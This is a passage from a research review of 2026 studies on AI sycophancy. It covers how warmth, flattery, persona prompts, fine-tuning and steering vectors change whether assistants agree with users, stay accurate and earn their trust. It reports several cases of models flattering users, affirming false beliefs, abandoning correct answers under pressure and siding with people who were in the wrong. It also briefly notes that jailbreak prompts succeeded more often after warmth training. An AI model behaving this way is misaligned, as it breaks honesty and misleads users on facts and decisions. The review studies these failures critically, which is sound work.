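Evidence on how an assistant's knowledge of the user affects its influence comes from studies of personalisation. In the flood-budget experiment, references to people's jobs or hobbies made a neutral assistant less persuasive. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, studied a less visible kind of personalisation. They asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week and rate messages encouraging exercise that GPT-4o had written for those moments. Half of the model's set-ups used the person's scores on a personality test.

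The personality scores had no detectable effect on how people rated individual messages. But people who saw a higher proportion of personality-based messages rated the messages overall as more personalised, appropriate and professional. Hofer and colleagues suggest that rapport builds through repeated exposure, much as accommodation theory predicts.

That explanation is speculative, because the researchers did not assign the proportions at random. The mix depended on which moments each set-up classified as suitable for a message, and therefore on what participants had been doing and how they had felt, which could also have affected the ratings. A personality score is also quite different from a shared history. Neither experiment tested an assistant that brings up something a user told it last month, which is probably closest to what people mean when they say that someone knows them.

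## Experiments that vary tone and agreement together

An assistant that agrees with a user tends to do so warmly, with praise in the same reply. If people trust a "sycophantic" assistant more than a plain one, the cause could therefore be the agreement, the praise, or perhaps only the combination.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read replies about personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". They judged the replies more sycophantic at each higher level, but trust and perceived competence did not rise steadily. The critical replies also seemed the least warm, so it is hard to tell whether participants were reacting to the criticism or to the lack of warmth.

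A factorial design avoids this problem by testing every combination of tone and agreement, as the flood-budget experiment did with warmth and tailoring. The researcher can then check whether agreement has a different effect in a warm voice than in a neutral one. This interaction is the difference between the two effects, each of which is itself a difference between two conditions.

### Flattery and agreement about self-driving cars

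In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 224 people in the United States. Each person discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for about six minutes. The researchers picked the topic because opinion on it was fairly evenly split in a pretest (45% positive, 40% negative).

Every version of the chatbot opened with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. The adaptive versions then took the person's side, with instructions to give supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. The consistent versions kept presenting both benefits and risks. The complimentary versions used phrases like "That's an excellent point!", while the neutral ones wrote in a professional style without praise.

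Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale. One of the three questions was whether it was "pretending something just to please its users", and agreeing with this lowered the authenticity score.

| Tone | Took the user's side | Gave both sides | Effect of taking the user's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

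Taking the user's side made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic, by 0.48 points, and the neutral one more authentic, by 0.38 points, an interaction of −0.86 points (p = .033). The interaction accounted for about 2% of the variation left over after the other factors in the analysis (partial eta-squared = .02). Sun and Wang had planned their sample around an effect about three times as large.

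There is reasonable evidence that tone changes the effect of agreement, but not much that agreement hurts a complimentary chatbot or helps a neutral one. Sun and Wang call the difference for the complimentary chatbot significant, but judging by the standard errors in the paper, its p-value would be about .09, and the neutral chatbot's about .19.

Agreement and praise also had separate effects. People felt less reactance, meaning irritation and resistance at being pushed, when the chatbot agreed with them (2.09 versus 2.75, partial eta-squared .04). When it complimented them, they felt more social presence, the sense of dealing with a sociable being (4.10 versus 3.56, partial eta-squared .03).

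### Does authenticity explain trust?

Sun and Wang conclude that agreement raised trust in the neutral chatbot and lowered it in the complimentary one. But they don't report average trust for the four groups or a direct test of whether the effect of agreement on trust depended on tone. They base their conclusion on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case perceived authenticity.

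The analysis first estimates how much the chatbot's behaviour changed perceived authenticity. It then estimates how much more trust people reported for each extra point of authenticity, allowing for which chatbot they used. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect.

For cognitive trust, which covers qualities such as reliability and expertise, the indirect effect of agreement through authenticity was 0.16 points lower with compliments than without them (95% interval 0.01 to 0.37). The corresponding differences were 0.14 for emotional trust and 0.12 for intention to keep using the chatbot. Dividing 0.16 by the 0.86-point interaction suggests that each point of authenticity went with about 0.19 points of cognitive trust. Agreement would then raise cognitive trust in the neutral chatbot through authenticity by about 0.07 points and lower it in the complimentary one by about 0.09,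 both tiny amounts on a seven-point scale.

Only the first step is experimental, because Sun and Wang randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not control how authentic each person found them. Someone who enjoyed the chat may have rated both authenticity and trust highly, and someone who already trusted the chatbot may have taken it to be sincere. The data fit the explanation, but other explanations could fit equally well.

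Agreement also raised cognitive trust by reducing reactance. The estimated gain was 0.25 points, more than the complimentary chatbot lost by seeming less authentic. The two estimates come from separate models, so adding them gives only a rough net effect. But it's quite possible that people trusted the complimentary chatbot more when it agreed with them, even though it seemed less authentic. The missing group averages would show whether they did.

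The four chatbots may also have been less distinct than Sun and Wang intended. Participants rated the complimentary versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81). One of the suggested compliments was "You're absolutely right!", which introduced some agreement into the versions that were supposed to stay balanced. One man whose chatbot was supposed to take his side said it "pleasantly countered my statements". The neutral versions were also more formal, so the effect of praise is hard to separate from that of register.

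### Whether opinions changed

On average, attitudes to self-driving cars didn't change significantly. Sun and Wang also counted the people whose initial opinion stayed the same or became stronger. They made up 73% of those whose chatbot took their side in a neutral tone and 68% of those whose chatbot took their side and complimented them. With balanced chatbots, the figures were 57% for a neutral tone and 60% for compliments.

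These numbers don't adequately support the paper's suggestion that neutral agreement may be the most effective at reinforcing beliefs. With about 50 people in each group, the difference between the two agreeing chatbots is two or three people, and anyone who completely ignored the chatbot counts as "reinforced".

The participants' comments are only anecdotal evidence. Among those whose chatbot flattered them and took their side, 26 were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose neutral chatbot agreed with him doubted that it was programmed to do so, explaining, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars."

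### When an assistant takes sides in a personal conflict

Agreement matters more when someone is deciding whether to apologise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. When asked for everyday advice, the models approved in about 87% of the answers that took a clear position, compared with 39% for human advisers. They also sided with the user in 51% of Reddit conflicts where the community had judged that person to be in the wrong.

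The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The reply or chatbot either approved of their behaviour or condemned it.

| Experiment | People | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect of approval on willingness to repair the conflict |
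|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

All effects are in points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to repair covered apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

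People also trusted the approving assistant more. In the live chat, approval raised trust in its abilities by 0.43 points and trust in its integrity by 0.45, both on a scale from 0 to 7. It also raised people's willingness to use the assistant again by 0.61 points out of 7.

Tone is unlikely to explain the live-chat results, because Cheng and colleagues told both chatbots to be polite, respectful and empathic. However, they compared approval only with condemnation, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people feel more at fault than they otherwise would. The researchers had considered neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) helps with this problem by comparing an agreeing assistant with an impartial one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges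 the user, all under identical instructions on tone.

### The same verdict in a friendlier voice

The first of the three experiments also varied tone while keeping the verdict fixed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title includes the four replies to one of the conflicts. In this conflict, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at his brother's home three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The machine-like approving reply begins "You're not in the wrong." The friendly one begins "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong."

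Friendliness had no significant effect on either judgement. When the reply was critical, a friendly tone raised people's sense of being in the right by 0.15 points (95% interval −0.16 to 0.47) and their willingness to repair the conflict by 0.12 (−0.18 to 0.43). It didn't significantly change the effect of approval on either judgement, but it did seem to change how people rated the assistant. Adding the coefficients in the preprint gives the effect of approval in each tone.

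| Outcome | Effect of approval, machine-like tone | Effect of approval, friendly tone |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Trust in the assistant's integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |
| Trust in its abilities | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |

The assistant with a machine-like tone seemed to have more integrity when it expressed approval than when it criticized. Approval gave the friendly assistant no such advantage, because people already trusted it well when it criticized. This resembles Sun and Wang's result, in a different setting and with a larger sample.

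The evidence is strongest for integrity, the only outcome for which the interaction remained significant after the published paper corrected for testing several outcomes. The interaction is −0.63 in the preprint and −0.57 in *Science*. The preprint gives −0.57, with the same interval as in *Science*, for willingness to use the assistant again, so the journal version may contain a copying error. With either value, approval has very little benefit when the tone is friendly.

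The friendly replies differed from the machine-like ones in the strength of their judgements as well as in tone. The machine-like critic says that the man's behaviour "demonstrates a lack of consideration", while the friendly critic says, more mildly, that the announcement "might have felt a bit insensitive". The word "definitely" also makes the friendly approval sound more certain. Reversing the verdict shifted how right people felt by two points, but these differences had no detectable effect.

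Cheng and colleagues infer that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to undo the harm of sycophancy. That seems right for the styles they tested, at least after a single reply to an imagined conflict.

### An assistant that was more accurate and less popular

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Naveed and Fain compared three personas for GPT-5.4-mini with a baseline that had no persona instructions. The objective persona put accuracy first and had instructions to push back on mistakes. The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed the user before gently raising concerns, and the hard-sycophantic persona never said that the user was wrong.

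On general-knowledge questions, all four scored between 53% and 54%. They differed greatly when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. (The personas also differed on ELEPHANT, which a later section covers.)

The researchers then had 200 people talk with one of the personas about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The table gives respect and satisfaction as differences from the objective persona on a five-point scale.

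| Persona | Correct on TruthfulQA after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 3.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 7.0% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 9.7% |

People felt that the objective persona treated their views with less respect, and they were less satisfied with it. They also trusted it less than the baseline, by 0.52 points. Approval rose as accuracy fell, but nearly all of the gain came between the objective persona and the baseline. The hard-sycophantic persona was another 51 percentage points less accurate than the baseline and not significantly more popular. A developer who makes an ordinary assistant more sycophantic may therefore gain nothing from it.

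Opinions changed in 36% to 39% of discussions with each persona, with no significant difference between them. But compared with the baseline, the objective persona moved people 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposal on a five-point scale. It also had about five times the odds of lowering someone's confidence in their opinion, although the overall test for this outcome narrowly missed significance after correction (p = .056). None of the proposals has a correct answer, so lower confidence could reflect either healthy or needless doubt.

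In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one persona. Those with the objective persona added 15 words on average, while those with the soft-sycophantic persona added 7. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The task may have been too easy for better feedback to matter, since a complaint about headphones is unlikely to contain hidden errors.

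The "gap" combines results from different tasks. Nobody in either study saw the model give up a correct answer on TruthfulQA, so the ratings don't show that people prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain also changed tone and agreement together. They told the objective persona to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, and the sycophantic ones to be warm and validating. People may have disliked being contradicted, or they may have disliked how the assistant did it. Naveed and Fain didn't test a warm assistant that holds its position or a cool one that gives way, so their results can't separate these explanations.

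### Why a plainer persona may not help

The experiment with friendly and machine-like replies suggests that telling an assistant to stop gushing could leave the main problem with flattery in place. Approval in a machine-like voice made people feel almost exactly as right as approval in a friendly voice did, and if anything they credited the machine-like one with slightly more integrity.

Agreement may also be harder to notice without the compliments. The comments about the "yes man" and the "good points" support this idea indirectly, as do the authenticity ratings. Sun and Wang asked participants whether the chatbot seemed to adjust its opinions to match theirs, but they report the answers only for agreeing and balanced chatbots, not separately for each tone. A breakdown by tone would have tested the idea much more directly.

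Seeing an assistant as objective doesn't give people much protection either. In the written reflections Cheng and colleagues collected, 7% of people who received approval described the AI as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who received disapproval. In the experiment that varied whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. The researchers didn't assign that impression at random, however, so approval may itself have made some people see the adviser as objective.

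These results don't show that a neutral tone causes sycophancy or that flattery is harmless. The conversations were short and mostly with GPT-4o, and someone who uses an assistant every day might learn to spot sycophancy in a neutral tone. But a developer can't tell from the absence of exclamation marks whether the assistant has stopped agreeing with users when they are wrong. In the coffee cart example, "The figures support your plan" would be just as wrong as "Amazing plan!", and the owner might be more likely to believe it.

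## How training or prompting a persona changes what a model says

A developer who wants a friendlier assistant can train a model on friendly text or tell it in the system prompt to be warm, hoping that only its manner changes.

### Training five models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, containing 3,667 answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite every answer to sound warmer, instructing it to keep the exact meaning and factual accuracy. The intended style included empathy, informal wording, inclusive pronouns such as "we", and language that validated the user.

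The researchers then fine-tuned, or further trained, five models on this small set of rewrites: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. After two passes through the data, all five sounded clearly warmer to human raters and scored clearly higher on SocioT Warmth. This automatic measure uses GPT-2, a small early language model, to calculate how much more likely a text is after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said".

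Each original model and its warm version answered questions from four tests: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medicine) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other disinformation). GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some described the user's feelings, their relationship with the model or what was at stake, and others stated a wrong answer as the user's belief. In one example, a user says they feel down, asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. Other warm answers mislead more subtly. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) describes a warm model that was asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack and called it "fascinating how it can sometimes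 provide relief".

### How large the effect was

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The simple average of these increases is 6.8 points, but the main estimate is 7.43 because it comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tests. The size of the increase changed when the question included more about the user.

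| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a much larger range of 10 to 30 points. This range can't refer to the averages for the four tests, which are all below 10 points, so it presumably describes the worst combinations of model, test and message. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write in a press release that warmth made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which is the top of that range and not a typical result.

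Some of the other figures are relative. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 16%, the increase is 6 percentage points, or 60% in relative terms. Ibrahim and colleagues report an average relative increase of 60.3%, which sounds far worse than 7.43 percentage points but describes the same results. They also use a relative figure when they report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs.

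Warm models' error rate was 11 points higher when the user expressed a false belief, but ordinary inaccuracy already made it about 7 points higher when the user expressed no belief. The remaining 4 points or so are a better measure of how much warmth training increased substantive sycophancy.

The published paper makes more cautious claims than the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). Its title uses "can" instead of "makes". The preprint reported that sadness nearly doubled the gap, based on a comparison of 11.9 with 6.8. The journal version compares 11.9 with 7.43 and reports a 60% increase.

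### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so the researchers tested the models on MMLU for broad knowledge and GSM8K for mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as the originals. General damage and weakened safeguards are therefore unlikely to explain the errors, at least in the larger models.

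Length was another possible cause, because the warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and so had less room for correct information. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. This adjustment has the same weakness as the one for readability in the flood-budget experiment, because the training itself changed the length. But the difference in length was small, and it could explain the result only if length mattered far more than it seems to.

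As the most important control, the researchers made "cold" versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o by fine-tuning them on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models under every condition, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. So fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always cause errors.

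Finally, the researchers put the warmth instructions in the system prompt of the same three models instead of fine-tuning them. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning, but errors still rose by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated false beliefs.

### Weak points and the researchers' replies

The design depends on the rewrites having the same substance as the original answers, but the researchers checked only 50 of the 3,667. If 2% of the rewrites (about 70) had changed the meaning, a check of 50 would have included none of them more than a third of the time. It's unclear whether 70 altered answers could do this much damage.

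A bigger concern is that the warm style deliberately included validation. An answer that starts by telling users their question makes perfect sense is already close to agreeing with them. The models may have learned to validate people, not just to sound friendly. If so, the study is still useful evidence about how developers make models warm, but weaker evidence about tone.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold answers could differ in more than warmth. The cold rewrites were concise and direct, and training a model to be direct might help it answer factual questions. For GPT-4o, the researchers also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version (a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 0.25), so that model may have changed less.

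The researchers accept that their tests might overstate the risk, because all five models date from 2024, commercial developers use more elaborate training than a single round of fine-tuning, and messages that combine a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare. They argue that the tests could also understate it, because they trained the models on ordinary conversations rather than the intimate ones a companion app might use. They add that many makers of such apps will probably rely on simple fine-tuning like theirs. They cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update, which a later section covers, as a sign that large developers face similar problems.

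### A replication with the original answers

The *Nature* study included no models trained on the unrewritten conversations. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset with more conversations (15,870) and fine-tuned three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

The models became less accurate with both the original answers and the warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by 7 points on TriviaQA and 5 points on MedQA in both cases. On TruthfulQA, it fell by 7 points with the original answers and 6 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests, not warmth.

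That is a serious challenge, but it doesn't explain why the cold models in the *Nature* study still performed so well after training on similar conversations. The two studies used different models, and Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations. They also gave TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests, in which a model can't make a correction vague as it can when writing its own answer. To settle the matter, someone would need to train the same large models on original, warm and cold answers.

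The replication also provides little evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy. Before any fine-tuning, the Llama model chose the answer that matched the user's view about 96% of the time on the sycophancy test, and the other models did so almost as often, so warmth had little room to increase the rate.

Shi and colleagues then ran a second experiment, whose results fit the *Nature* study better than the paper's title suggests. They built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every answer warmly. In the other, the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm for questions that invite sycophancy, and warm for emotional support. Most of the accuracy losses shrank or disappeared in both versions. They also tested the models on MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts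 what it says when asked neutrally.

| Honesty score on MASK | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone depends on subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models scored lowest with uniform warmth. MASK had only 125 questions, so each figure could be several points off, and the firm examples may have taught the models to hold their position as well as to sound firm. Still, the results suggest that warmth does the most harm when an honest answer is unwelcome.

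The replication also casts doubt on SocioT Warmth. When Shi and colleagues asked people which of two replies was more empathetic, the measure matched their choice only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. This is less of a problem for the *Nature* study, because human raters also found its fine-tuned models warmer.

### Personas set by a prompt

A prompt can have opposite effects on different models and tasks. Shi and colleagues used the warmth instructions from the *Nature* study as a system prompt and found that GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. The same prompt halved Llama-3.1-8B's score in medical reasoning but raised its score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions led it to work step by step. A prompt that asked for warmth only in reply to emotional content avoided most of the damage to GPT-4o-mini.

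In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had each model rate how agreeable the personas were. The models then responded to 4,950 opinions, each followed by a question such as "Don't you agree?"

In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. But in those nine models, the average character agreed less than the plain assistant did. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time without a character and 5% of the time on average with one. An agreeable persona may therefore be more sycophantic than a blunt one but less sycophantic than the assistant with no persona.

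The prompts asked for opinions, so disagreeing did not make an answer more accurate. The researchers also used keywords to decide whether a reply agreed, so a character's unusual way of talking could have caused some replies to be miscounted.

There is some evidence on current models from *FIGS* (2026), which tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It used 390 conversations that tempt a model to be sycophantic and 110 in which the user deserves some validation. By default, the models failed between 26% and 64% of the sycophancy conversations. A "factual" prompt reduced this for every model, but all eight then failed more often to give validation that was warranted. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures of this kind rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-6-Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. (A later section returns to Isley and colleagues, who prompted 2026 models to be receptive.)

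### Why warmth might reduce accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that warmth and evasion often occur together in the human text that models learn from. Someone comforting a friend may skip a correction or tell a white lie, much as politeness theory predicts. A model trained to produce the comforting phrases could learn the evasions too.

The other explanation concerns the human ratings that developers use to train assistants. If raters prefer a pleasant wrong answer to a blunt correct one, the model learns to put the relationship ahead of accuracy when they conflict, and warmth training strengthens this habit. All five models in the *Nature* study had already been trained as assistants, so the study can't separate the explanations. Repeating it on models that had only learned to predict text would help, because human ratings couldn't have affected them.

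Either way, the model would have to link warmth with agreement. Researchers have started to look for such a link in its internal activity.

### Persona vectors

While a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a character trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to find one with a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers give the model pairs of system prompts that encourage or discourage a trait such as sycophancy, and another model checks which responses show it. They average the activations for responses with and without the trait, and subtract:

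v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

To steer the model, researchers replace h, the activation at one layer (a stage of processing), with h + αv while the model generates text. A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative one weakens it.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors can also predict how fine-tuning will change a model's personality. For example, models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in unrelated conversations, apparently because the training moves them along an "evil" direction they already had. Warmth training might likewise move a model in a direction that makes it more agreeable in general.

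Pushing a model's activations towards warmth can also push them towards sycophancy, depending on how much the two directions overlap. If activations contained only two numbers, with warmth pointing along (1, 0) and sycophancy along (0.6, 0.8), pushing the model 5 units towards warmth would also move it 5 × 0.6, or 3 units, towards sycophancy. The 0.6 is the cosine similarity between the directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case the push would not affect sycophancy.

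### Agreement and praise inside a model

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of overlap for agreement and praise, using arithmetic problems and simple facts that the models could get right when asked neutrally. Agreement was sycophantic if the model repeated a user's wrong answer, such as 5 for 18 − 12, and genuine if it agreed with the correct answer, 6. Either response could also include praise, such as "You are brilliant."

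In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine agreement (with a true claim) and sycophantic agreement (with a false one) were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07, so the model was representing the two differently. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with a similarity below 0.2 throughout.

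The researchers then steered the model along each direction. Steering along the sycophantic-agreement vector changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 points across layers, and changed each of the other two behaviours by at most 1 point on average. Steering was less selective in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering praise changed praise by 39 points and one kind of agreement by 8.

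This is further evidence that removing compliments may not reduce sycophantic agreement, but it doesn't show that warmth in general is separate from agreement. The praise consisted of short phrases added to simple answers, and a model may easily represent such phrases separately from agreement. Empathy and validation are probably more closely tied to agreement than praise like "You are brilliant" is.

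In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found overlap between warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. Steering it away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but its warmth also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. When they mathematically separated the steering directions for the two traits and steered towards warmth and away from sycophancy together, sycophancy was 51.5 and warmth was 43. This was a better compromise, though the model was still much colder than it was before steering. Steering towards warmth alone did not increase sycophancy, but the score was already so high that it had little room to rise.

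Inaccuracy and giving in to pressure may also need separate remedies. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering Gemma-3 towards truthfulness improved its answers but did little to stop it from changing them when users objected. Steering against sycophancy made it change its answers less often but did little to improve their accuracy. This fits the *Nature* results, in which most of the warm models' extra errors appeared even when the user stated no belief.

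Steering a model towards a character can change how much it agrees with users without relying on the sycophancy direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) applied vectors for general roles, taken from Lu and colleagues, to two models. Steering towards a skeptic, a judge or a devil's advocate reduced the models' preference for the user's opinion. The reduction was 68% as large as that from a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2, and 98% as large in Qwen 3. The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, and peaceable roles did not reliably make the models agree more. In Qwen 3, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, so part of the effect there may have come from disturbing the model in any direction.

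Agreement can also have several internal causes that are hard to distinguish from the text alone. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a Gemma 2 model to agree out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. A classifier given only the text identified the persona 58% of the time, while one given the activations was always right. Differences between the prompts could explain some of this result, but the activation classifier was still 97% accurate when only the situation varied.

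However, steering experiments need cautious interpretation. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) did not find a direction for giving in to pushback. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable, so a vector that works may not be the one the model normally uses. Even if researchers can steer warmth and agreement separately, ordinary training may still change both.

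### Attempts to train warm models safely

Developers can use persona vectors to limit the damage during training. In preventative steering, a developer adds the sycophancy vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning is less likely to teach it to the model. The method preserves MMLU scores, but Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that it changed which requests models refused. Ibrahim and colleagues also found a problem that mostly did not show up in MMLU scores, so a good score is weak evidence that a change of persona is harmless.

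Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four small models on warm rewrites made in the same way as those in the *Nature* study. After this training, prompts designed to bypass safeguards succeeded more often on two of the models. This differs from the *Nature* result on refusals, perhaps because Cheung and Yang used smaller models and different tests.

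They then rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and the assistant's answers to be warm but calming. Models trained on these conversations learned to stay friendly with difficult users. All four became warmer and safer than the originals on the researchers' measures. When the researchers rewrote only the users' messages, the models mostly stayed safe but did not become warmer.

Cheung and Yang did not test whether these models corrected false beliefs, and the models' MMLU scores fell slightly. For the red-teaming half of the safety results, software counted any response without typical refusal wording as harmful, which is a crude test. One response that the researchers present as a warm refusal gives no torture instructions when a user requests them, but does not explicitly refuse. It expresses uncertainty about what the user means and offers to help if they explain.

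## How the user's wording changes the answer

Users can unintentionally change a model's answer by how they phrase the question. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) gave models factual questions in African languages and then suggested a wrong answer. When Qwen3-8B had first answered correctly in Twi, a language of Ghana, one wording of the follow-up led it to choose the wrong answer 70.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a paraphrase.

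Every prompt in a sycophancy test has a register, such as confident, hesitant, polite or curt. A model's score may therefore depend partly on how the researchers happened to write the prompts, which is a problem for anyone comparing scores.

### Tag questions across 106 models

Someone who asks "This is a good paper, right?" also shows which answer they want. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured the effect of tags like "right?" on 106 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The prompts covered 20 personal decisions, each with two reasonable options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow and whether to rent or buy a home. The models could reply only yes or no.

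Parikh asked about each option neutrally, with the confident tag "right?", and with the tentative tag "maybe?". Because the neutral question could itself affect the result, Parikh used three versions of the whole set of questions.

| Neutral question | Said yes when neutral | Said yes to "right?" | Said yes to "maybe?" | Models agreeing significantly less with "right?" than when neutral | Models agreeing significantly more |
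|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% | 35 | 8 |
| The same, after mentioning both names | 31% | 29% | 59% | 14 | 12 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% | 81 | 0 |

On average, the confident tag made models agree less, whereas a sycophantic model should agree more. In the first version, the effect of "right?" on agreement ranged from −42 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 to +32 for MythoMax, a small open model. Newer releases in the same family tended to resist the tag more, though this trend was weaker in the second version and absent in the third. Some of the agreement at the top of the range came from a tendency to say yes, since MythoMax's +32 fell to +4 when Parikh had models answer with letters instead.

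Newer models can still be led by a user's wording. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" reveals the same preference as the leading question, and it raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average, to about 72%. A consistent adviser would call at most one name in each pair the better choice, so its rate could not exceed 50%. The models must often have endorsed whichever name the user had picked.

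This may be fine when naming a cat, since the owner's preference is a good reason to choose a name. It is more worrying when deciding on a job offer, and half of the decisions were similarly serious. We also can't tell from the results how often the models disagreed, because a "no" could mean that the model declined to choose.

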